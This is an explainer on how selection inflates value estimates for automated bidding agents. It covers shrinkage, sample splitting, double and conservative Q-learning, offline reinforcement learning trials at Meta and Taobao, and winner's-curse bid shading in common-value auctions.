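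The agent flips each of the eight fair coins twice. If one lands heads both times, its posterior mean is 75%, so the agent prefers it to the 70% coin. At least one fair coin lands heads twice 90% of the time. The agent therefore picks the best coin only 10% of the time, slightly less often than if it picked one of the nine at random.

The defender replied that the prior is at fault, since someone who expected the coins to be roughly fair would not make this mistake. That is true, but it doesn't help an agent that has no reason to expect roughly fair coins. More data would help, because the agent's prior implies that a third of the coins should land heads twice in a row, whereas a quarter of fair coins do. With 800 coins, the agent would expect about 267 pairs of heads and see about 200, which is enough to reject the prior, but with eight coins the difference is too small to notice.

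The objection is therefore weaker when the agent has more comparable results. The laptop refurbisher buys 250 lots a year and learns what each one sells for, and Chris Smith expects shrinkage to work in that situation. His objection is stronger when the agent is considering a new kind of product or a single large acquisition.

Even then, the agent may not need an exact prior. In the example, trade B remains better than trade A as long as τ² + 5m is less than 14, with m and τ in thousands of dollars. The agent can therefore choose B if it is sure that the average trade earns less than $1,000 and that the standard deviation of the true values is below $3,000. Commenters on the forum similarly suggested favouring options that look good under many priors. Others replied that the option favoured by the most priors may owe part of its count to luck, so selection inflates this measure too.

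### Corrections that need no prior

Ben-Haim also asks where the probability distributions would come from, and suggests a method that doesn't need them. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value, then picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the most standard errors without its true value falling below that minimum. If the minimum is zero, trade A's estimate could be 6/4 = 1.5 standard errors too high and trade B's could be 3/1 = 3, so the agent picks B. If the minimum is above $2,000, it picks A. The method is closely related to the pessimistic lower bounds used in training. It requires a minimum instead of a prior, and it doesn't predict what the chosen trade will earn.

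In sample splitting, the agent appraises each lot twice, chooses by the first set of appraisals, and uses the second appraisal of the chosen lot as its forecast. The forecast is right on average if the second appraisal is unbiased and its error is independent of the first appraisal, because the error is then unrelated to the choice. Two appraisals by the same language model may not have independent errors, because they are likely to share mistakes.

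Splitting the data also leaves the agent with less information for the choice. Suppose two lots differ by $500 in true value, and the agent has four independent appraisals of each lot, each with a standard error of $1,000. If it uses all four to choose, it loses an average of $120 by sometimes picking the worse lot. If it uses two to choose and keeps two for the forecast, the average loss is $154. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision in the forecast by swapping the two halves and averaging the results.

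The bootstrap repeats the selection on simulated data to estimate how much the winner's average overstates its true value. A program draws new samples from the original data, picks the winner in each, and compares the winner's average in that sample with its average in the original data. It then subtracts the typical gap from the original winner's average. Berman and colleagues found that some versions of the bootstrap subtract too much when the options are nearly equal.

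*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) corrects the winner's estimate using the fact that it must be higher than the runner-up's. As Berman and colleagues explain, this condition cuts off the part of the bell curve below the runner-up's estimate. The corrected estimate is the value that, if true, would make the observed estimate the median of the remaining distribution.

| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate for the winner |
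|---|---|
| $9,500 | $11,470 |
| $11,000 | $10,430 |
| $11,400 | $4,660 |

The estimate for a clear winner needs almost no correction, but when the top options are nearly tied, the correction can produce an absurdly low figure. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also propose a hybrid method that limits the correction. With two options, it keeps the corrected estimate within about three standard errors of the original, so the last figure in the table could not fall below about $8,500.

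In their simulated experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that the best method depends on the goal. A company may want to forecast how the chosen treatment will perform, estimate how good the best available treatment is, or lose as little as possible by choosing the wrong one. The table shows which methods they recommend for each goal and for 95% intervals. They measure the difference between treatments in standard deviations of individual outcomes, where 0.2 to 0.5 is small to moderate and 0.8 is large.

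| Goal | No difference | Small to moderate difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the chosen treatment without bias | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| Estimate the best treatment's value without bias | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Avoid choosing the wrong treatment | Does not matter | No correction | No correction |
| Give reliable 95% intervals | Sample splitting | The hybrid method or empirical likelihood | No correction |

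Empirical likelihood, adapted for this problem, finds the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, without assuming a normal distribution.

A forecast that is right on average can still be far off in individual cases, so a company may prefer a slightly biased one that varies less. Berman and colleagues tested this with simulations that imitate Optimizely, a platform for online experiments where they estimate that 82% of treatments have no effect. With few treatments, cross-fitting had the least bias but shrinkage had the smallest average squared error. As the number of treatments grew towards ten, the bootstrap's squared error fell below that of shrinkage. Choosing the treatment with the highest raw average lost the least from wrong choices throughout.

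That last result comes from experiments that divide people equally between treatments, so the estimates are about equally reliable. An agent choosing between trades A and B has a less reliable estimate for A. Sample splitting, the bootstrap and the hybrid method would all lower its forecast for A, but none is designed to adjust the ranking for A's larger standard error. Shrinkage does that, provided the agent has a reasonable idea of how much the true values of such trades vary.

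## Training a bidding policy without inflated values

The corrections so far apply to a finished list of estimates. Many bidding agents instead learn a policy (a rule that assigns a bid to each situation) by trial and error or from records of past auctions. Training can involve millions of choices between noisy estimates, and the agent calculates each new estimate partly from earlier ones, so overestimates can build up before it places any real bids.

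An agent needs a policy when one bid affects later ones. Suppose the laptop refurbisher now buys its lots at daily auctions and gives the agent a fixed budget for the week. Money spent on Monday isn't available on Friday, so the best bid on Monday depends on what the rest of the budget could earn later.

### How Q-learning works

Reinforcement learning describes such a problem in terms of states, actions and rewards. Here the state is the day and the remaining budget, the action is the bid, and the reward is the profit from that day's auction. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. This value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and makes the best choices afterwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

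After each auction, the agent updates one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size η determines how far the old estimate moves towards the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Suppose the agent estimates that a $9,000 bid on Monday is worth $1,500. It wins and makes a profit of $400, and its highest estimate for any Tuesday bid is $1,400. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target is $400 + 0.9 × $1,400 = $1,660. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the estimate for the Monday bid rises to $1,516.

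In a shortcut known as bootstrapping, the agent uses Tuesday's estimate instead of waiting to see what it earns during the rest of the week. But the $1,400 is the highest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to be too high.

### How overestimates spread

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the error in one update. If m actions are equally good, and their estimates have independent errors that are uniform between −ε and ε, the target is too high on average by

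γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

This is the earlier formula for uniform errors, multiplied by the discount factor. It is also the largest overestimate that uniform errors can produce, since the worst case is again when all actions are equally good. The overestimate is zero if the best action is so much better than the others that its range of estimates doesn't overlap with theirs.

With five equally good bids and errors of up to $300, Friday's highest estimate is $200 too high on average. If γ = 0.9, this makes Thursday's targets $180 too high. Thursday's estimates also have errors, so the highest of them is $380 too high, and Wednesday's targets are 0.9 × 380 = $342 too high. Monday's targets are $619 too high. Over a much longer sequence, the excess would approach $1,800, or $19,800 with γ = 0.99.

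Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) uses roulette to show how Q-learning's overestimates build up. A simulated player could place any of 170 bets of $1, nearly all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or leave the table, which paid $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning's estimates for the value of each bet were all between $22.63 and $22.67. A different step-size schedule lowered them only to about $9.60.

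The player overestimates all the bets almost equally but knows the exact value of walking away, just as the refurbisher knows the exact value of buying nothing. As a result, the player keeps gambling.

Overestimates can also make an agent rank its actions incorrectly. Thrun and Schwartz considered tasks in which the only reward is one point for reaching a goal. The correct values rise slightly as the agent gets closer, and an overestimate larger than one of these increases can make a position farther from the goal look better than a closer one. For a path of 60 steps with five actions at each, they calculated that Q-learning is likely to fail if the errors can exceed 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward. In their simulated robot task, learning failed completely when the discount factor was 0.98 or higher.

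Modern agents usually estimate values with a neural network because there are too many states for a table. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, studied DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses such a network, on Atari video games. DQN's estimates were often well above what its policies earned, and in two extreme cases its scores dropped when the overestimation began. The games had no randomness, so the errors came from the network's approximations rather than lucky results.

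The designer of a bidding agent also has to decide how many bid levels to allow. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that in a simple problem with normally distributed rewards, the overestimate after n rounds is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, where k is the number of actions (here, bid levels) and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With more bid levels, the agent has more values to estimate and fewer observations of each. Going from 10 levels to 100 makes this bound about 4.5 times as large, and bringing it back down takes about 20 times as many rounds.

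### Separating the choice from its value

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables of estimates, A and B. After each experience, the agent picks one of them at random to update. If it picks A, it finds a*, the action with the highest value in A for the next state, but takes the value of a* from B:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + η [r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

Updates to B swap the two tables' roles. Because each table learns from different experiences, the errors in B are unrelated to A's choice of a*, as in sample splitting.

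The value from B is right on average for a*, the action with the highest estimate in table A, but a* isn't always the best action. Suppose two bids are worth $1,000 and $900, and every estimate has a standard error of $100. The estimates in table A put them in the wrong order 24% of the time, so the value from B averages $976, $24 less than the best bid is worth. The highest estimate in a single table averages $1,020. So double Q-learning replaces an overestimate with an underestimate, and *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) points out that the designer can't directly control the size of either.

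Other methods deliberately lower the target by training two or more value estimates and using the lowest. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) does this for problems where actions can take any value in a range, as bids often can. In an actor-critic method, an actor network chooses the action and a critic network estimates its value. Clipped double Q-learning, the paper's method, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates for the action the actor chooses. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) instead finds the lowest of several estimates for each action, then takes the highest of these.

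The table compares the methods when each uses two sets of estimates with independent, normally distributed errors. The figures are average errors in the value of the best action, measured in standard errors.

| Method | Two equally good bids | Ten equally good bids | One bid far better than the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning (one set) | +0.56 | +1.54 | 0 |
| Double Q-learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
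| Clipped double Q-learning | −0.28 | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| Maxmin Q-learning | −0.10 | +0.67 | −0.56 |

Taking a minimum does the most harm when one bid is far better than the rest. The agent is then in no danger of choosing wrongly, but both minimum-based methods still subtract more than half a standard error from the bid's estimated value. When ten bids are equally good, maxmin needs more than two estimates per bid to remove the overestimate. The designer can lower the bias further by adding estimates, though the right number depends on the problem.

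In practice the errors are rarely independent, because both critics learn from much the same data. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) finds that the underestimation disappears when the critics are highly correlated. A correlation of 0.75 halves the 0.56 in the last column. Correlation also weakens the protection against overvaluation, because both critics can then overvalue the same bid.

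Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver's Double DQN picks an action with the current network and values it with an older copy of the same network. This made value estimates on Atari games much more accurate and improved scores, but the copy shares many of the current network's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained two sets of estimates that learn from each other, as in the original tabular method. Their method beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and reduced overestimation further, but ran 11% slower.

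An underestimate is usually safer than an overestimate because it doesn't attract the agent to a bad action. But it can still cost money if the agent has a budget. If it underestimates what its remaining budget could earn later in the week, it bids too much today.

### Learning from logged data alone

An agent that learns by bidding can correct some of its overestimates. It tries the overvalued bid, makes less than it expected, and lowers the estimate. But few companies would let an untrained agent practise with real money, so agents are often trained on logged data instead, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The overestimates then remain because the agent can't test its estimates during training.

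Overestimation is worst for bids that the earlier policy rarely or never made. A neural network estimates their values by extrapolating from other bids, and training steers the policy towards the bids with the highest estimates.

Pessimism ranks each action by a deliberately low estimate:

score = mean − β × standard error

The agent takes the action with the highest score. A larger β makes it more cautious. Suppose the log contains many auctions with a bid of 2 and only a few with a bid of 5.

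| Bid | Mean profit | Standard error | Score with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The agent bids 2, although the average profit in the log was higher for a bid of 5. It would bid 2 for any β above about 1.05.

Agents that can gather new data often add a bonus for uncertainty, which encourages them to try actions they know little about. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, turn this bonus into a penalty. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last decision and subtracts the penalty at every step, so an overestimate late in the week is less likely to inflate the values for Monday.

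### What pessimism guarantees

For a single decision, the guarantee follows from a short argument. Let μ(a) be the true value of action a and Γ(a) its penalty, and suppose every penalty is at least as large as the error in the corresponding estimate. Let â be the action with the highest score and a* the action that is truly best. Then

μ(â) ≥ score(â) ≥ score(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The true value of â is at least its score because the penalty covers any overestimate. The score of â is at least that of a* because the agent chooses the action with the highest score. The score of a* is at most 2Γ(a*) below its true value because the estimate is too low by at most Γ(a*), and the score subtracts another Γ(a*).

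The agent therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, however little data there is on the others. If it instead chose the action with the highest mean, â, it could lose up to Γ(a*) + Γ(â), and â could be the action with the least data. Jin and colleagues call this danger spurious correlation, in which an irrelevant action misleads the agent because it happened to do well in the log.

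They prove a similar result for sequences of decisions, where the loss depends on the penalties along the path that the best policy would take. The result doesn't require the log to cover every action, as earlier theory usually did. It requires two other things:

- The penalties must be large enough to cover the errors in all states and actions at once, with high probability.
- The log must come from the same decision problem that the agent will face. The earlier policy may have chosen its bids in any way, and may have changed over time, but given the recorded state and bid, the outcomes must follow the same probabilities.

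Jin and colleagues also prove that when rewards and changes of state depend linearly on known features, no algorithm can have a much better worst-case loss than pessimism. The possible improvement depends on the number of features and the number of decisions. If the log contains little about the best policy's actions, the loss can still be large, and no method can avoid this.

β = 2 can be too low because it has to cover all the errors at once. With 1,000 equally good bids and equal standard errors, the highest estimate is 3.24 standard errors too high on average. Subtracting two standard errors leaves it 1.24 too high. With ten bids, the same subtraction makes it 0.46 too low.

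### How pessimism differs from shrinkage

Pessimism and shrinkage both favour options with reliable estimates. Shrinkage estimates what an option will earn on average, whereas pessimism estimates the least it will earn, so pessimistic scores are deliberately too low.

The two can lead to different bids in the example above. Suppose such bids earn 0.20 on average, and their true values have a standard deviation of 0.20. Shrinkage leaves the estimate for a bid of 2 at about 0.30 and reduces the estimate for a bid of 5 from 0.50 to 0.35, so the agent bids 5. It would bid 2 only if such bids earned less than about 0.10 on average.

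With no prior information, a bid of 5 has an 84% chance of being better than a bid of 2. A pessimistic agent still bids 2 because the profit from that bid is almost certainly at least 0.28. It may give up a lot of profit by doing so, since the true value of a bid of 5 could plausibly be as high as 0.90. Pessimism makes sense if a bad policy could do serious damage before anyone noticed, or if there is no trustworthy prior. If the company has good records of similar bids and can absorb an occasional loss, shrinkage should earn more.

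A pessimistic score is also a poor forecast. If the refurbisher based its sales targets on such scores, it would usually beat them and might plan for too little repair capacity.

### Conservative Q-learning

A neural network doesn't come with a standard error for each value, which makes the lower-bound rule hard to apply directly. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for one by adding a penalty to the training objective. In its most common form, the network's values minimise

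α × E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q̄(s)] + ½ × E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

Here E is an average over the logged data, and Q̄(s) is the average value of the actions the earlier policy takes in state s.

- The squared term is ordinary Q-learning, which moves the value of each logged action towards its target.
- The term log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, including ones that aren't in the log. Minimising it pushes down the highest values.
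- Subtracting Q̄(s) pushes the values of logged actions back up, so the penalty falls mainly on unfamiliar ones.
- The weight α sets the strength of the penalty compared with the squared term.

Suppose the network assigns values of 1, 2 and 5 to three possible bids. The log contains the bids valued at 1 and 2 equally often, but never the one valued at 5. The smooth maximum is 5.07 and the logged average is 1.5, so the bracket equals 3.57. Training reduces it mainly by lowering the value of the unlogged bid. The squared term doesn't counteract this because that bid has no logged outcomes.

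Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, a version of this method doesn't overestimate the policy's average value in any logged state, though it can still overestimate the values of individual actions. The α required for this guarantee falls as the log grows. On many benchmark tasks, their policies collected two to five times as much reward as those from earlier offline methods.

The right α is hard to know in advance because it depends on the units of the reward and the quality of the log. Measuring profit in cents instead of dollars multiplies the squared term by 10,000 but the penalty by only about 100. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the method did worse on simulated walking and running tasks as the share of random actions in the log rose. The penalty favours actions common in the log, which helps less when many of them are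 bad.

### Meta's production trial

Meta tested conservative Q-learning on its advertising platform, where automated agents bid on behalf of advertisers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) starts from the company's existing bidding rule, a formula with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers. The team used neural networks to find better values for these numbers and then discarded the networks. The deployed policy was the same formula with new values, so engineers and advertisers could still understand it.

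To collect data, the researchers added random noise to the bids, with a standard deviation of 5% and a cap of 50%. The noise reduced performance by about 0.5%, close to the most that Meta would accept for two weeks on a small share of traffic. If that share was 5%, the improved policy would make up the loss in about two days. The log covered about 200,000 week-long campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions, one per minute for each campaign.

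Korenkevych and colleagues also adapted the penalty to bidding by comparing the logged bid only with bids within 50% of the one the existing rule would make. Sensible bids differ between campaigns by factors of a thousand or more, so comparing the logged bid with every possible bid would waste most of the calculation.

The researchers chose the penalty weight in a simulator. Training was unstable when the weight was small, and with a weight of 1.0 the policy hardly changed. A weight of 0.1 led to steady gains of more than 0.5% in the simulator. Even then, the critic overestimated the returns of some campaigns, especially those with small budgets.

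| Live test | Gain in main performance measure | 95% interval | Ad impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 0.17% | 0.05% to 0.30% | About 50 billion |
| After launch | 0.16% | 0.03% to 0.27% | About 50 billion |

Each test lasted a week. The test after launch compared the new policy with the old one again. Meta had already decided to adopt the new policy by then, so selecting a policy that got lucky in the first test can't have inflated this result of 0.16%, which nearly matches the earlier figure.

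The live gains were about a third of the simulated ones. Korenkevych and colleagues say the gains were limited partly because, as a precaution, they made the policy use the old formula and stay close to the old bids. The trial is evidence that pessimistic training can safely improve a well-tuned bidding rule, but not that it can find a much better one.

### Generative bidding and the return of the value estimate

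Since the Meta trial, much of the research on automated bidding has moved to generative models, which learn to produce sequences of bids much as language models learn to produce sequences of words. The Decision Transformer, a widely used example, learns to predict the next bid in a logged campaign from the campaign so far and the total value the campaign went on to earn. The company then enters the total value it wants, and the model produces bids that tended to go with that total in the logs.

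This removes the maximum over estimated values and the bootstrapping, so overestimates can't spread from step to step. But the model only imitates the log, so if the company requests a higher total than any logged campaign achieved, the model has to extrapolate, and its training includes no test of whether the resulting bids are good.

Mou, Lv and colleagues therefore brought back a value estimate in *Enhancing Generative Auto-Bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025). They trained an evaluator on logged campaigns with known results to predict a whole campaign's total value, then trained the generative model to produce campaigns that the evaluator scored highly. In live tests with 6,000 advertisers over 19 days on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, sales were 3.0% to 3.4% higher than with each of four other methods, including a Decision Transformer and an offline reinforcement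 learning method.

Searching for a high score exposes this system to the optimizer's curse again, since the model can find campaigns that the evaluator overrates. The evaluator correctly ranked pairs of real campaigns outside its training data about 75% of the time. Mou and colleagues use one constraint to keep the generated campaigns close to logged ones, and another to limit how sharply they change as the requested total rises. In separate live tests, adding the first constraint raised sales by 1.1% and adding the second raised them by 1.8%. Without the two constraints, the model produced campaigns that spent far too much or left much of the budget unused.

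Other recent systems also combine generated bids with some prediction of their results:

- Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large-Scale Pre-trained Models for Automated Ad Bidding Optimization*, train a value estimator alongside the bidding model and let the model explore by scaling past bids up or down by as much as 20%. At the Chinese delivery company Meituan, sales rose by 2.18% and the return on advertising spending by 10.68%.
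- Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-Bid*, predict the future value and cost of several alternative bids close to the current policy's choice, and train the policy to move towards the most promising ones.
- Yang, Zuo and Kim (2026), in *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling*, don't generate bids at all. Their model predicts how total cost and total value respond when the agent scales all its bids up or down, and a simple calculation then finds the scale that meets the budget and the cost target. It beat the strongest competing method by 7.8% on AuctionNet, a simulated benchmark.

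A model that only imitates past bids doesn't need a value estimate, but the systems that try to improve on those bids still use one. These systems predict the results of a whole campaign, or the rest of it, directly from logged outcomes, which avoids the build-up of errors in Q-learning. They can still choose a bid because its predicted result is too high, and they limit this risk mostly by staying close to the logged data. Their gains aren't comparable with Meta's because the platforms, starting policies and measures of success differ.

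### What the log leaves out

An auction log usually records an item's value only if the agent won it. Meta's reward, for example, adds up the value of the auctions won in each minute and counts the rest as zero. This correctly measures what a campaign earned, but not what the lost auctions would have been worth if the agent had bid higher.

The items an agent lost can differ systematically from those it won. Suppose half the laptop lots are worth $10,000 and half $12,000, but the listings don't show which are which. A well-informed rival bids $8,000 for the cheaper lots and $10,000 for the better ones. The refurbisher's old policy always bid $9,000 in second-price auctions, so it won only the cheaper lots, at a profit of $2,000 each.

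A model trained on these wins values every lot at $10,000, so it predicts no extra profit from outbidding a rival who bids $10,000. But a bid of $10,500 would win every lot and make $2,000 on each, doubling the total profit.

The log can also make high bids look too good. Suppose an experienced buyer used to inspect the machines and bid $11,000 only on those in excellent condition, but didn't record the condition. Bids of $11,000 then appear very profitable in the log. An agent that makes the same bid without an inspection will overpay for ordinary machines.

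Pessimism doesn't correct either error. A thousand such records would give a small standard error, so the penalty would be small too. The buyer's inspections also violate the second condition in Jin and colleagues' theorem, because the outcomes in the log depend on something the recorded state omits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) makes the general point that a log can be used to predict a new policy's results only under assumptions about how the old policy chose its actions.

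Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their logs contain outcomes only for the bids the agent made. They aim to predict results in the conditions where the agent will operate, not to measure the true effect of every possible bid. They rely on the variety of bids that different advertisers, budget controls and experiments already produce. That variety helps less if the old policy changed its bids for reasons missing from the log. Randomizing some bids is more reliable.

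### Caution, and rivals who react

Pessimism can also keep an agent from gathering the data it needs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded actions even if their true value is high. If an agent avoids high bids because it has few records of them, its next log will contain few as well. If high bids are profitable, retraining on the agent's own logs won't reveal it. Excessive caution is also harder to detect than recklessness, because missed profits don't appear in the accounts and losses from reckless bids do.

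A company can't easily tune the penalty from the log either, because estimating how well each setting would perform again requires outcomes the log didn't record. Meta had a realistic simulator for this purpose and still needed live tests. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any sign, and that results are sensitive to settings like these. A company that tries many penalty weights in a simulator and reports the best result also risks the optimizer's curse again.

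All these methods assume that the market, including rival bidders, will respond to the new policy as it did to the old one. If the refurbisher's agent starts to win more of the better lots, other dealers may raise their bids, and the profits in the log will no longer be available. Lei and colleagues report that shifts in competition and user behaviour often make offline-trained bidding systems perform worse after launch. Staying close to the old bids makes a strong reaction from rivals less likely, but the penalty measures only how scarce the data are, so it does not account for changes in the market since the company collected them.

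## Setting a bid that allows for what winning reveals

An agent's bid matters only if it wins, and in a common-value auction, winning is evidence that the other bidders had lower estimates of the item's value. The agent should therefore estimate the item's value assuming its bid wins, and base the bid on that estimate.

### The value of an item given a win

In *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, Kagel and Levin (2001) use a model that makes this correction easy to calculate. An item has the same value V for each of n bidders. Each bidder's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within ε of V, and the errors are independent. V is equally likely to lie anywhere in a wide range, so the bidders have little prior information about it.

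Suppose the agent's estimate is x. On that evidence alone, V is equally likely to be anywhere from x − ε to x + ε, and it averages x. If the agent also learns that its estimate is the highest of the n, low values of V become more likely. For a given V, the chance that one rival's estimate is below x is u = (x − V + ε)/(2ε), and the chance that all of them are is uⁿ⁻¹. With each value of V weighted by that chance, u averages n/(n + 1), as it did for the largest of n uniform errors. Converting u back to V gives

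E[V | x is the highest of n] = x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If x = 50 and ε = 12, the correction is 7.2 with four bidders and 9 with seven, so the item is worth 42.8 or 41 on average when the agent wins. If all the bidders bid their own estimates in a first-price auction, the winner would overpay by the amount of the correction on average.

The formula assumes that the bidder with the highest estimate wins, which is true if all bidders follow the same rule and bid more when their estimates are higher. It also assumes that each bidder sees only its own estimate. Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, accept the formula for that case but show that it is wrong if the auctioneer announces the lowest estimate to everyone. Each bidder then has two estimates, and the correction has to start from their midpoint.

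### Why shrinkage is not enough

Shrinkage would leave the estimate of 50 unchanged, because the prior here carries almost no information. Items that the agent estimates at 50 are worth 50 on average, but those it wins are worth only 42.8 on average with four bidders.

A useful prior reduces the estimate but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the laptop refurbisher's agent bids against seven other dealers for a lot it estimates at $12,000. Such lots are worth $10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and each dealer's estimate has a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation.

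| What the agent takes into account | Expected value of the lot |
|---|---|
| Its own estimate | $12,000 |
| Its estimate and the prior | $11,000 |
| Its estimate, the prior and the fact that it won | About $10,440 |

The earlier proof that shrinkage eliminates disappointment applies to an agent that chooses among options using only its own estimates. In an auction, rivals' estimates also affect which lots the agent wins. Shrinkage gives the average value of all lots that look the same to the agent, including those it would lose to a rival with a higher estimate.

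The agent has to combine the estimate, the prior and the win in one calculation, rather than calculate the two corrections separately and subtract both. With no prior information, the correction for having the highest of eight estimates would be about $1,420. Subtracting that from the shrunken $11,000 gives $9,580, which is far too low because shrinking the estimate toward the prior has already corrected part of the likely error.

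### Leaving room for a profit

A bid of 42.8 in the four-bidder example would only break even on average, so in a first-price auction the agent should shade its bid further to make a profit. The auctions it loses by doing so would have earned it almost nothing.

How much further depends on how the rivals bid. Auction theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of bidding rules, one for each bidder, in which no bidder can gain by changing only its own rule. In this model the equilibrium bid is approximately x − ε, or 38 in the example.

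To see why, suppose every rival bids its own estimate minus ε. Let b be the agent's bid and t = V − b the profit it would make by winning. A rival bids less than b if its estimate is below b + ε, which has probability 1 − t/(2ε). The chance of beating all n − 1 rivals is therefore (1 − t/(2ε))ⁿ⁻¹ for any t between 0 and 2ε. The agent's bid affects which profits are possible, but not how the chance of winning depends on profit.

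With an estimate of 50, the agent knows that the item is worth at least 38 and at most 62.

- A bid of 38 makes profits from 0 to 24 possible.
- A bid of 39 makes profits from −1 to 23 possible. The agent adds cases in which it loses money and gives up some highly profitable cases, though it would almost never have won those.
- A bid of 37 makes profits from 1 to 25 possible. The agent gives up the cases with a profit between 0 and 1 and gains nothing in return, because a rival always outbids it when the profit would be above 24.

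The best bid is therefore 38. This is also true if the rivals shade by less than ε. The agent then wins less often, but raising its bid would only add purchases at a loss.

The winner's expected profit is the value given a win minus the bid:

x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) − (x − ε) = 2ε/(n + 1)

This is 4.8 with four bidders and 3 with seven. Kagel and Levin point out that bidders need most of the shading just to avoid a loss. The correction for winning accounts for 60% of the shading with four bidders and 75% with seven.

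The exact equilibrium bid includes a small extra amount, the boundary term, because V cannot fall below some minimum v:

(2ε/(n + 1)) × exp[−n(x − v − ε)/(2ε)]

If the minimum is 20, this adds 0.24 to the bid of 38 when there are four bidders and less than 0.02 when there are seven. The term matters only for estimates near the bottom of the range. The model's formulas also need adjusting when x is within ε of either end of the range, because the agent can then rule out some of the values around its estimate.

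### Why more rivals can call for a lower bid

In a first-price auction with private values, a bidder should bid higher against more competitors, because more rivals make it riskier to hold out for a large profit. If values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of the bidder's value, where n is the total number of bidders. A bidder whose value is 50 should bid 37.5 against three rivals and 42.9 against six.

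With common values, more rivals also mean the winner's estimate is likely to be further above the true value. The correction for winning therefore grows as the profit margin shrinks. In the uniform model the two changes cancel, so the bid stays at 38 however many rivals there are.

With normally distributed errors and little prior information, they don't cancel. The correction for winning then equals the overestimate calculated earlier for n equally good options. If M is the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the correction is the average of M and the total equilibrium shading is the average of M² divided by the average of M, both in standard errors.

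| Bidders | Correction for winning | Profit margin | Total shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 1.51 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.29 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.22 | 1.76 |

*All amounts are in standard errors.*

An agent has reason to bid more when a third bidder joins, because competition between two bidders is weak, but to bid less with each additional bidder beyond four. If its estimate has a standard error of $1,000, a dealer should bid about $1,510 below that estimate against three rivals and about $1,760 below it against nine. An agent that learned to bid more against more rivals in private-value auctions would make the wrong adjustment here, as human bidders often do.

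### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction the agent's bid doesn't set the price it pays, so it has no reason to shade its bid for profit, but it still has to allow for what winning reveals. Milgrom and Weber (1982) prove that in equilibrium each bidder bids what the item would be worth if the highest rival estimate were exactly equal to its own, rather than anywhere below it.

A tie matters because a small change in the bid affects the outcome only when the highest rival bid is very close to it. In the uniform model, the value given a tie at the top is x − ε(n − 2)/n. For an estimate of 50, that is 44 with four bidders and 41.4 with seven, so here too more rivals call for a lower bid. With two bidders it is 50, so the agent doesn't need to bid below its estimate.

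A bid of 44 is reasonable even though the item is worth only 42.8 on average when the agent wins, because the agent pays the second-highest bid, which is lower. Suppose the highest of its three rivals' estimates is 46. That rival bids 40, and given both estimates the item is worth 43 on average, so the agent makes 3. If the highest rival estimate is 58, that rival bids 52, but the item is worth only about 51.5. The agent would have to pay 52 to win, so it is better off losing. The proof generalises this comparison. Winning is worthwhile whenever the agent's estimate is above the highest rival estimate, and the agent wins in exactly those cases if it bids what the item would be worth on average were the two estimates equal.

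### Open ascending auctions

In an open ascending auction, or English auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. The agent can learn from the prices at which others drop out. Milgrom and Weber analyse a version used in Japan in which everyone sees the current price, and a bidder who drops out cannot return.

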